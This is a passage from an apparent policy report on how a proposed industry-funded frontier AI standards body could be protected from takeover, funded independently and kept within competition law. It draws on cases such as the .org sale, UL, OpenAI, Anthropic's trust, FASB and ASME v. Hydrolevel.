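| Merger | The whole body | All incorporated forms | Both boards, often with members or shareholders, and a public authority for a Swiss foundation |
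| Conversion to a for-profit | A body that can have owners | Mainly US non-profits | The board and any members, often with a state official or court |
| Departure | Staff, contributors and know-how | All | Only the people who leave |

A non-profit has no shares, but it can still have something close to an owner. If its bylaws name another organisation as its only member, that organisation usually elects the board and can rewrite the bylaws. Whoever replaces it as the only member gets the same powers.

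Mergers between standards bodies are often friendly. The Linux Foundation, for example, was formed in 2007 when a Linux development laboratory merged with the Free Standards Group, which wrote a compatibility standard. But a founder that disliked SAFA's board could propose merging SAFA into a body whose board it preferred.

A company can also drop its public purpose while remaining a company. Elon Musk's xAI became a benefit corporation under Nevada law in 2023 and quietly gave up that status in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. A year later, xAI still described itself in court as a benefit corporation.

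### The attempted sale of .org

Public Interest Registry (PIR) is a non-profit that runs shared infrastructure for the public, though it isn't a standards body. It runs the master list of internet addresses ending in .org, which many charities use. Its sole member is another non-profit, the Internet Society, which created PIR after winning the right to run .org in 2002.

In November 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for about $1.13 billion. PIR would first convert from a Pennsylvania non-profit corporation into a for-profit limited liability company. Ethos would then own all of it, and PIR would have to repay a $360 million loan that helped finance its own purchase.

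The Internet Society had a respectable reason to sell PIR. The sale would have replaced income from one product with a similar income from many investments. PIR had paid it more than $48 million in 2018, and an endowment of $1.13 billion earning 4.5% a year would bring in about $51 million.

The charities that used .org had no vote. PIR's directors could hardly resist, since PIR's sole member was the seller. Three outsiders had some power over the deal:

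- **Pennsylvania.** The state's attorney general could review PIR's conversion to a for-profit, and a court had to authorise it.
- **ICANN.** The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which coordinates the internet's address system, had a contract with PIR. Under section 7.5, PIR needed ICANN's written approval for a change of control, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold.
- **California.** The state's attorney general supervised ICANN, a California non-profit. On 15 April 2020 he urged ICANN to refuse.

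ICANN's board refused on 30 April. In its *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020), the board said that ICANN would be exchanging a partner with a public mission for one with duties to investors, and that the loan would burden PIR without benefiting it or its users. Ethos planned to hold the investment for ten years but had made no enforceable commitment to do so, and PIR would not disclose exactly how much each investor would own.

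In return for approval, PIR had offered binding promises to limit price rises until June 2027 and to set up a "Stewardship Council" that could veto changes to its policies on censorship and user data. But PIR's board would approve the council's members, so ICANN's board feared that the new owners could capture the council. ICANN's board also objected that ICANN would have to enforce commitments that PIR's non-profit structure had largely ensured until then.

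Ethos said that ICANN's rejection of the sale set a "dangerous precedent" (Murphy, 2020, *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*). Vint Cerf, a former chair of ICANN and one of the internet's designers, had favoured the sale, according to ICANN's reply to him (Botterman, 2020, *Ethos/PIR decision*). ICANN left PIR free to apply again if Pennsylvania approved the conversion.

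PIR's non-profit form slowed the sale and made it more public, but ICANN stopped it under its contract with PIR. It's hard to know whether ICANN would have refused without pressure from California. ICANN's board wrote that the California attorney general's letter did not by itself determine the outcome, but he had threatened to take "whatever action necessary" to protect non-profits.

### How UL sold shares and kept control

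UL, the safety laboratory that lost its tax case in 1943, has since split into three organisations. UL Research Institutes does safety research and UL Standards & Engagement writes standards. Both are non-profits. UL Solutions, a company with outside shareholders, tests, inspects and certifies products and sells software and advice. It also owns the UL Mark, which manufacturers put on certified products.

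UL Solutions listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. UL Standards & Engagement, the non-profit that had been its only shareholder, sold 38.87 million shares at $28 each, according to Latham & Watkins (2024), the law firm that advised UL Solutions. The sale raised almost $1.1 billion, all of it for the non-profit.

UL Standards & Engagement kept control because each of its remaining shares carries ten votes, compared with one for an ordinary share. UL Solutions' *S-1/A*, a filing for the listing, put UL Standards & Engagement's voting power right after the sale at 98.4%, assuming the underwriters bought no extra shares. UL Standards & Engagement later sold more shares, including 12.5 million at $78 each in December 2025, but still held 94.3% of the votes, according to UL Solutions' *Prospectus Supplement* (2025).

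If all the controlling shareholder's shares carry ten votes each, its 94.3% of the votes comes from about 62% of the shares. It could sell down to just over one-eleventh of the shares, about 9%, and still have a majority of the votes. But some events would convert its shares into ordinary ones, which could end its control sooner.

An outside investor can't take over UL Solutions by buying shares on the stock exchange, because UL Standards & Engagement holds most of the votes. But UL Research Institutes is the sole member of UL Standards & Engagement, so anyone who gained control of the research non-profit would also control the standards and those votes.

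The arrangement also gives UL Standards & Engagement a financial interest in the company that tests products against its standards. A new standard can create demand for testing and raise the value of UL Standards & Engagement's shares in that company. If SAFA copied UL, its standards staff would need protection from colleagues who managed the investment. SAFA should also keep its mark in the non-profit, because a certification company that owned the mark could keep using it if the two separated.

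### What attorneys general could do about OpenAI

OpenAI began as a non-profit and later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed ending the non-profit's control of the subsidiary. The non-profit would get shares in return and use them to pay for separate charitable work. The open letter "Not For Private Gain" asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, arguing that the plan was illegal.

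OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 after outside pressure, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. In October it completed a different recapitalisation, which turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and held shares then worth about $130 billion.

The two attorneys general let this version go ahead in return for commitments. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation can also stop a model's release.

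An attorney general can get such terms because a charity's assets, including its control over a company, must serve its charitable purpose. If a charity gives them away or sells them for less than they are worth, the state can sue. A lawsuit could have delayed OpenAI's fundraising for years, so the threat of one gave the two states considerable leverage.

State attorneys general have much less power over what happens after a conversion than over the conversion itself. In OpenAI's case, they don't choose the OpenAI Foundation's directors and can't readily make them stop a risky model, because courts usually leave such judgements to the board. When the recapitalisation took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The states also did not preserve the old cap on investors' returns, under which any value above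 the cap would have gone to the non-profit.

SAFA would get this protection mainly if it were a charity. A business league's money normally serves its members' common interests, so if SAFA were one, an attorney general would have weaker grounds to object to it selling its standards to a founder. This may matter more than the modest tax differences between the two exemptions.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

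Hugging Face is an ordinary company, so it has no charitable purpose for an attorney general to supervise. Developers share more than 3 million AI models on its platform, which 200,000 companies also use. On 3 September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. Nvidia competes with other chip makers to supply the chips that run those models.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before and called the concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI", according to Lilly's *It's Official* (2026). But Nvidia was already a shareholder, having joined a 2023 funding round that valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion. Hugging Face had other bidders in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Jensen Huang Says $12.9B Is What It Took To Close The Deal*. Its shareholders stood to receive about $11.9 billion, and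 the platform's 18 million users had no vote.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised in the company's announcement that the platform would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia chips to use it. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep this promise, because more developers training their own models means more customers for its chips. But users probably can't enforce a promise made in a blog post. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia did not initially say whether his departure changed the plans, according to Infobae's *La salida de Jensen Huang de Nvidia pone en duda el apoyo* (2026).

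Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face had not closed by 4 December. Nvidia still aimed to complete it in the first half of 2027 and to keep the platform independent, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Two unnamed people told Reuters that the Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia gain control of a basic distribution point for AI (NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*). The department could ask a court to block the purchase or could negotiate conditions, but only to protect competition. A share-based SAFA could be bought in the same way if its founders received a good enough offer.

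### When people leave and the shell stays

A body can also be emptied without a sale if its staff leave. OpenAI's board, then in charge of the non-profit and everything below it, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. Three days later Microsoft announced that it would hire him. Microsoft had promised jobs to all of OpenAI's 700 employees, and nearly 670 of them signed a letter threatening to follow Altman unless he returned and the board resigned, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025).

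OpenAI's board had full legal authority, but it would have been left with about 30 employees if it had refused to reinstate Altman. He returned within the week and most of the directors left, though nobody had bought shares or amended the bylaws to force this outcome.

A rival can also take both the technology and the staff. In 2025 Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, a chip startup, and hired its engineers without buying the company. If SAFA borrowed its technical staff from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, those companies could recall them and continue the work elsewhere. SAFA would still own its name and its existing standards, but the standards would soon be out of date.

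SAFA's best protection is to employ its own experts and require every contributor to grant it a permanent licence to drafts and test methods. Former contributors could then start a competing standard, but they could not stop SAFA from revising its own. Neither measure would help if all three founders stopped paying, because SAFA could not keep its staff.

### Locks, consent rights and trademarks

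An asset lock prevents a body's assets from going to private owners. UK community interest companies have one by law. They can generally transfer assets only if the transfer is either at full market value, to another body with an asset lock, or for the benefit of the community. US rules on private benefit place similar limits on charities.

An asset lock protects the value of the assets but not necessarily their use. A locked SAFA could sell its standards to Google at a fair price, and the money would stay locked while Google took over the standards. The .org sale would have had much the same result, because the Internet Society would have kept the proceeds for its mission. To prevent this, SAFA's charter would have to forbid the sale of its standards and mark at any price, and make that rule hard to repeal.

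A dissolution clause determines who gets the assets if the body closes. A US charity must give them to another charity or a government, or use them for a similar public purpose, but a trade association can often divide them among its members. If SAFA were a business league, its founders might be able to close it and share out the copyrights unless the bylaws named another recipient. The clause doesn't apply if a buyer keeps the body open.

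Consent rights worked in the .org case because ICANN was not a party to the sale and would not have shared in the proceeds. SAFA could give a similar right to a public agency or a group of universities. The contract should cover mergers, asset sales and a new sole member as well as share sales, or the parties will use whichever route it omits. It should also avoid the words "unreasonably withhold", which invite a lawsuit over every refusal. Even a well-drafted right lasts only as long as the contract, and its holder has to be willing to use it. ICANN took more than five months and about 30 briefings to decide.

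On a staggered board, only some directors face election each year. If SAFA had nine directors and replaced three a year, a buyer with most of the votes would need two annual elections to win a majority. Staggering gives staff and outsiders time to object, but it offers no protection if the sitting directors support the sale, or if the buyer can change the bylaws or remove directors early.

A takeover is less attractive if a separate body owns the trademark. Suppose an independent trust owned SAFA's mark and licensed it to SAFA only while no AI developer controlled SAFA. A developer that bought control would get the offices and files but not the right to issue the certificate that customers recognised. The trust would need the money and expertise to check how SAFA used the mark, because under US law an owner that licenses a mark without controlling quality can lose its rights.

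### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, uses a special share to keep investors from controlling the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single "Class T" share, which pays no dividends but lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic intends the Trust to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company.

The seven co-founders hold another special share, with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public investors hold the other 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. On a board of nine, the Trust would choose at least five directors and the founders could elect up to four. An outsider who bought every publicly traded share could not elect a director without the founders' or the Trust's support.

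This also keeps business partners' money separate from their votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock and Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion. Neither purchase gave the buyer a majority of the board. Both companies can still influence Anthropic as suppliers and sources of finance, which no voting rule can prevent.

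The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and has to act through the directors it elects. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, so the company has some influence over its overseers. A supermajority of shareholders can also change the arrangement, a provision Anthropic calls a "failsafe". Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

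Anthropic's argument for the failsafe is reasonable, because a trust that nobody can overrule might make a disastrous mistake. But the people who can overrule this trust are the ones it is supposed to restrain, and their interests may change once the founders leave. Anthropic plans for that by switching to a staggered board with three-year terms when most of the founders have gone, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

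SAFA could use the same device without issuing shares. Its bylaws could give an independent trust a special membership with the power to appoint most of the board and to veto any sale, merger or conversion. If the trust needed a check, a court or public authority should have the power to overrule it, rather than the founders, who would be the most likely buyers.

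## Who pays, and whether outsiders believe the body is independent

Even if an independent trust appointed SAFA's board, SAFA would still need funding, most likely from the companies whose models it would assess. Whether that would make it dependent on them involves several separate questions.

### Four kinds of independence

A standards body is legally independent if no contributor can choose its board or overrule its decisions, and financially independent if it could keep operating after losing any one contributor. Its personnel are independent if its decision-makers don't work for the companies concerned or expect to work for them soon. It has a reputation for independence if outsiders believe it is independent, regardless of its bylaws.

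A body can be legally independent, financially independent or trusted by outsiders without being the other two. Public Interest Registry lived on fees from .org addresses and needed no donors, but its parent could still put it up for sale. A foundation with its own trustees and three large donors is legally independent but relies on those donors for money. In the 1930s, insurers controlled Underwriters' Laboratories and manufacturers paid for its tests, so it had neither kind of independence, yet builders and inspectors relied on its label. They had some reason to trust it, because fire insurers lose money when an unsafe product burns down a house.

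A body that refuses the industry's money may still not be seen as independent. METR, an AI evaluation non-profit, says it takes no money from AI companies. But *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, tied METR to Anthropic through a charity that, according to the article, helps to fund METR. A co-founder of the charity works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. This gives people who already distrust Anthropic a reason to distrust METR too, though it doesn't show that METR ever softened a finding.

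Few people understand frontier models well without having worked for the companies that build them, so a ban on hiring former employees of these companies would exclude many of the best candidates. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI, the federal evaluator, because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director resigned after about three months. A ban on current employees and shareholders, with a waiting period before anyone returns to the industry, would exclude fewer candidates.

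### How easily a contributor can withdraw its money

| Source of money | What an angry contributor can do | When the body feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary gifts | Stop giving | Almost at once |
| Membership dues | Resign, and lose its vote and early access to drafts | At the next renewal |
| Certification fees | Stop buying certificates, or go to a more lenient certifier | As certificates expire |
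| Endowment | Nothing, once it has paid | Only if the capital runs out |
| Compulsory levy | Lobby whoever sets the levy | When the law or the budget changes |

Certification fees are the hardest to judge. If customers insist on a certificate, a developer that stops paying for it will lose them, so the certifier can be strict. If customers don't care or accept a rival's certificate, a large developer can threaten to leave. Fees also give a body the same reason AIUC has to set easy standards.

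An endowment is money that a body invests so that the returns can fund its work. In the example budget above, SAFA spends $65 million a year. At a return of 4.5%, it would need an endowment of about $1.44 billion, or $481 million from each of its three founders. The total is large for a standards body but only about a seventh of the $10 billion that Google reportedly spent on Anthropic's stock in November. An endowment that the founders promise to pay in instalments gives the body much less protection, because they can stop paying after the first one.

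A cheaper arrangement is a contract with a long notice period. Suppose each founder pays $20 million a year and must give three years' notice before stopping. A founder that resigns over a strict standard still owes $60 million, and SAFA has three years to replace that income. Unlike a fixed five-year contract, this one has no final year when the board must worry about renewal. A founder could still refuse to pay, so SAFA would need enough in reserve to sue.

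A compulsory levy offers the best protection against influence by any single contributor, but only a government can impose one on companies that haven't agreed to it. FINRA's fees come close to a compulsory levy, because brokerage firms generally have to join FINRA and pay them to deal with the public. Critics still say it favours the firms that fund it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly made this complaint, and a former head of enforcement said FINRA's fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to comply, as Kahn recounts. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, though SLCG advises law firms on securities cases and so has an interest in finding bad brokers.

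A levy stops one firm from punishing the body by withholding money. It does less to protect the body from pressure by the firms as a group, since they remain its only source of income.

### How American accounting standards came to have a levy

American accountants tried three arrangements between 1959 and 2002, and each one removed a kind of dependence that the last had left in place.

From 1959, the Accounting Principles Board, a committee of the accountants' professional association, set accounting standards. Its roughly 20 members were unpaid and kept their jobs, many of them at accounting firms whose clients had to follow the standards. A member who supported an unpopular standard could therefore lose business for his firm.

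In 1962 Congress created a tax credit for companies that bought equipment. A company that bought a $1 million machine with a ten-year life could get a credit of $70,000. The Accounting Principles Board wanted companies to spread the benefit over the machine's life, which in this example would add $7,000 a year to profits. Many companies preferred to report the whole credit immediately. Several of the largest accounting firms declined to enforce the board's method, the SEC accepted both methods, and in 1964 the board did too.

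After more disputes of this kind, the accountants' association asked a committee under Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner, to design a replacement. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) took over in 1973, with seven paid, full-time members who had to cut ties with their former employers. A new body, the Financial Accounting Foundation, appointed the members and raised the board's funds, much as the IFRS Foundation does for its boards. This made FASB independent in its personnel and largely independent in law.

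FASB still relied on voluntary contributions from accounting firms and companies, along with sales of its publications. In 1976 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee accused the eight largest accounting firms of dominating FASB. An email that emerged in 2002, the year after the energy company Enron collapsed, illustrated the danger of voluntary contributions. In it, Enron's auditor discussed whether Enron should give $500,000 over five years to the trustees of FASB's international counterpart, and wrote that the company wanted to know whether the money would give it access to the people making the rules.

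The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced the contributions with an annual fee on companies with publicly traded securities. The SEC reviews FASB's budget each year, and companies then share the cost in proportion to their market value. If the fees totaled $40 million, a company with 2% of the total market value would owe $800,000, even if it opposed FASB's latest standard. Accounting firms don't pay the fee. The law also requires most of the trustees to come from outside those firms.

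FASB no longer depended on donors, but Congress could still put pressure on it. In March 2009, during the financial crisis, members of a House subcommittee pressed FASB's chairman to loosen the rules on valuing banks' assets and threatened to legislate if he did not. FASB loosened them three weeks later. In 2014 the White House budget office applied automatic federal spending cuts to FASB's fee, although companies, not taxpayers, paid it.

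A levy on frontier AI developers would be weaker than FASB's fee in one respect, because it might have half a dozen payers, and they could easily agree to lobby Congress against it. FASB's fee falls on thousands of companies, so no single one matters much to its budget.

### What happened when auditors stopped depending on their customers

The best evidence on who should pay comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many polluting factories there had to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

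Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Of 473 factories, 240 kept the old arrangement. The other 233, chosen at random, came under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
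3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings sat just below the limit, so the auditors were probably inventing them instead of measuring badly. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. (A standard deviation measures how widely the factories' emissions differed.)

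The experiment tested the new rules together, so its results don't show precisely how much of the improvement came from central payment and how much from the checks. A frontier AI body that copied only the central fund might see less improvement.

The results carry over well to auditing and certification. The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to hire their own external auditors, which is close to the system that failed in Gujarat. SAFA could instead collect the money and assign auditors from a list. Random assignment would work less well with few developers and few qualified auditors, some of whom would have conflicts of interest, but even a random choice among three auditors is better than letting the developer pick. Repeating measurements would also be harder, because an audit of whether a developer follows its safety framework depends partly on judgement, while an engineer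 can recheck a chimney's emissions with a second probe.

The Gujarat experiment provides much less evidence about writing standards than about auditing. An instrument can correct a false smoke reading, but not a committee's choice of a lenient threshold. Gujarat's regulator could also penalise or close factories, which is probably why more honest audits reduced pollution. SAFA would have no such power under its reported plans.

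### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

The US chemical industry adopted Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes, in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, required its members to take part. For most of the following decade, it didn't require outside auditors to check compliance, and it was not known to have expelled anyone for breaking the codes.

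King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care with non-members from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered about 3,600 facilities owned by roughly 1,500 companies, about 130 of which were members. US law required these facilities to report their toxic emissions publicly. King and Lenox weighted the emissions by each chemical's toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and industry.

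Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. After the programme began, their relative performance improved more slowly than non-members'. A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), followed plants until 2001 and estimated that participation raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

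Neither study assigned companies to the programme at random, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data missed. Companies also reported their own emissions. But the results fit a simple explanation. When the public judges an industry as a whole, a dirty company can join a respected programme, benefit from its reputation and do little. Sam Altman described a similar shared reputation in AI when he said that people get "very scared" at any implication that some companies might not do the right thing, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*

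This evidence is more relevant to whether companies follow a standard than to whether they write a good one, since the codes may have been sensible. Frontier developers are also fewer and more visible than chemical companies, so a laggard would find it harder to hide among responsible members. But King and Lenox could discover the problem only because the law made companies publish their emissions. Unless SAFA makes developers publish comparable figures on safety incidents, outsiders will not be able to tell whether membership changes anything.

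### RISC-V's move to Switzerland

The country where a body is based can also affect whether outsiders trust it. RISC-V is a freely available standard for the basic instructions that a computer chip carries out. The RISC-V Foundation, which maintained it, was a Delaware non-profit with members around the world, including Chinese companies.

In May 2019 the United States restricted exports to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. IEEE, an American body, responded by barring Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals, but lifted the ban within days after the US government clarified the rules. A similar order could have affected foreign members of the RISC-V Foundation, which was also incorporated in the United States. Its chief executive, Calista Redmond, told Reuters that November that members had said they would be "a lot more comfortable" if it were incorporated elsewhere.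 A new Swiss association, RISC-V International, took over in 2020.

The RISC-V foundation's move to Switzerland had limited practical effect. US export rules generally don't cover technology in publicly available standards, so American law had not stopped the foundation from sharing its specifications before the move. American companies and engineers still had to obey US law afterward. In 2023 several members of Congress urged the Commerce Department to restrict Americans from working with Chinese companies on RISC-V, and the foundation's Swiss address would not have prevented such a restriction.

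The move reduced the risk that a US order aimed directly at the organisation would cut off its foreign members. It also seems to have reassured them, although the effect is hard to measure because RISC-V was growing quickly anyway. It had the opposite effect on some Republicans in Washington, who accused the foundation of helping China. Moving to another country therefore cannot make a body look neutral to everyone.

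For frontier AI, where the models are located may matter more than where the standards body is. Observer's *Inside Cohere's $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026) reports that the June export-control order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, from the company's newest models. If a Swiss SAFA had been testing those models, its non-US staff would presumably have lost access too. A body that only published standards could have kept working.

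### The "cartel" objection

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, set out his "cartel" accusation in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* on 13 September 2026. He argued that the leading laboratories were using fear to win control over both the rules and the pace of AI progress. Two days later he told an investment summit in Toronto that solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*).

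Gomez compared the plan to the credit-rating industry. In 1975 the SEC gave three rating agencies official status without publishing criteria for how others could earn it. Bond issuers also paid the agencies to rate their bonds. Twenty-five years later there were still only three agencies with that status, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

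Gomez's version is slightly unfair to the SEC, which recognised several more rating agencies in the 1980s and 1990s before mergers brought the number back to three. The ratings system is still a good comparison for SAFA's plan to qualify auditors, because it combines a closed list with payment by the companies under assessment. Congress set out a registration procedure in 2006, and about ten agencies now have official status, but the original three still issue the great majority of ratings. SAFA should publish its criteria for auditors from the start, though this alone may not produce much competition.

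Gomez's second comparison was with European carmakers, who won an exemption from competition law in 1985. They had argued that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers needed control over who sold and serviced them. The safety concern was real, but that control also protected the manufacturers' profits, and Gomez sees the same mixture in the AI companies' proposals.

Cohere has its own commercial interest in this argument. It sells AI that governments and companies can run on their own systems, outside the control of American suppliers. It has agreed to merge with the German developer Aleph Alpha in a deal that values the combined company at about $20 billion, and it received a "huge number of inbounds" from potential customers after the June order against Anthropic, Observer reports. Distrust of American laboratories is good for Cohere's business. But people without that interest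 have raised similar concerns. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said that AI companies' requests for antitrust exemptions could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026)

The laboratories' best reply is that nobody else can do the work. Hassabis wanted industry to supply most of the money because a standards body would have to attract world-class staff and pay for large-scale testing. ETV Bharat reported that industry insiders doubt CAISI's expertise as well as its resources. Those doubts, and a president who dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", are obstacles to the government leadership Gomez prefers.

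The reply is strongest on expertise, since any standards body, public or private, would need the developers' engineers. It is weaker on money and computing power, because a levy or a long contract can secure both without giving the provider a vote. FASB has taken companies' money since 2002 without letting them choose its members. One proposal, discussed later, would go further and fund specification writing only with money from outside the industry.

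Fladgate notes that Elon Musk has suggested that competing laboratories test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill, the computers and a motive to find faults. They also have a motive to exaggerate those faults, and the developer under test would have to trust its competitors with its secrets.

In June, AI executives offered the G7 governments a shared standards framework. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) took a position between Gomez and the laboratories. It recommended accepting the offer on condition that governments and civil society join the process and that the results be enforceable. This would answer Gomez's complaint about who takes part, provided the newcomers had votes and their own money. A university or consumer group that relied on SAFA's founders for travel costs and technical staff would find it hard to oppose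 them, even with a seat on the committee.

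## Competition law and liability when rivals write standards together

Competing companies would use SAFA to agree on how to handle their products, even with universities and consumer groups on its committees. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on such agreements, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It applies to a standards body whatever its legal form.

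### Why a joint company is still an agreement

The teams of the National Football League compete for fans who buy caps and shirts, but since 1963 they have licensed their logos mainly through a joint company, NFL Properties. In December 2000 the teams authorised the company to grant exclusive licences, and it gave Reebok a ten-year licence to make caps for every team. American Needle, a cap maker that lost its licence, sued. The league argued that NFL Properties was a single firm, which cannot conspire with itself, and two lower courts agreed.

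In *American Needle v. NFL* (2010), the Supreme Court unanimously held that NFL teams were competitors making an agreement when they voted on trademark licences, because each team owned its trademarks and pursued its own profits. The test was whether the arrangement joined "independent centers of decisionmaking", not how many legal persons were involved. The Court sent the question of whether the teams' licence to Reebok was illegal back to the lower courts, and the parties settled in 2015.

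If directors from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic voted on a SAFA threshold, a court would probably treat the vote as an agreement among the three companies, because each sells its own models. Directors with no ties to developers would weaken that argument. But if the founders promised one another to follow those directors' decisions, the promise itself would be an agreement between competitors.

### Tests, release conditions and slowdowns

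US courts judge agreements between competitors in one of two ways, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and bare agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. They judge the rest under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An AI safety standard could fall under either test, depending on what it commits developers to do.

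An agreement to measure models' cyberattack skills with the same tasks is probably lawful, because each developer still decides when to release its model and can advertise a better score. The main danger is that rivals learn each other's release plans through the testing. A developer that submits a model in March reveals that it may release it in April, so the testers should keep submission dates confidential.

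An agreement not to release a model that fails the test is riskier because it can keep products off the market. Courts would probably apply the rule of reason if the agreement addressed a specific danger and went no further than necessary. The risk would grow if the founders pressed cloud companies to refuse uncertified models, since that would shut out developers that never joined the agreement.

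Agreeing to slow development carries the greatest legal risk. If three developers each release a model every four months and agree to wait six months instead, their customers get six new models a year instead of nine. A shared cap on computing power for training would also restrict output, but less visibly. Holland & Knight doubts that any safety justification could succeed if a court classed the agreement as a bare restriction on output. It thinks companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and set their own timetables.

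Safety is a weak defence partly because of a 1978 US Supreme Court ruling against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society barred its members from competing on price and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the society could not defend its rule by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI developers could argue instead that a model less likely to escape control is a better product, which is the kind of benefit courts weigh. But safety standards also protect people who aren't customers, such as most victims of an engineered pandemic, and it's unclear how a court comparing effects on competition would count that protection.

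Joint technical work can also turn into an agreement to delay. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme to hold back pollution-control devices, and the companies settled without admitting the charge. An agreement to delay among AI developers would still need a legal justification, even though the developers would say that the delay protects the public.

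### How two volunteers used ASME against a competitor

In 1971, a maker of boiler parts used two volunteers and a letter to do damage similar to what the steel companies did by packing NFPA's meeting with 230 people.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit, maintains a boiler code that most US states had written into law. The code required a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel sold a version with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller. What followed had four steps:

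1. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice-president, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and the chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer, drafted a letter asking whether a device with a time delay met the code.
2. McDonnell & Miller sent the letter to ASME, whose staff forwarded it to Hardin in the normal way.
3. Hardin prepared the answer to the question he had helped write. Because he treated it as an unofficial reply, he didn't have to consult the subcommittee. The reply warned that the water could fall to a dangerous level during the delay, and an ASME employee signed it on the society's letterhead.
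4. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople told customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

ASME told Hydrolevel in 1972 that the code did not prohibit time delays, but customers remained wary. Hydrolevel sued. Its rival's parent company and the insurer settled, but ASME went to trial and lost. The jury put Hydrolevel's losses at $3.3 million before tripling, though an appeals court later found the damages excessive.

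In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable by six votes to three, although it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. Customers believed the letter because it carried ASME's authority, and ASME had given Hardin the position that let him use that authority. The majority also reasoned that ASME was best placed to supervise its volunteers and would do so more carefully if it had to pay for their abuses. The dissenters thought it unfair to impose triple damages on a non-profit for conduct it had neither authorised nor benefited from.

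SAFA would have to interpret its standards often, because new models will not fit definitions written a year earlier. If an engineer on loan from one founder answered a question about another developer's model, SAFA could be held liable, as ASME was. It should have its own employees answer such questions, publish each answer with the name of whoever asked, and let any developer whose product is at stake respond first.

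### The 2004 US law on standards bodies

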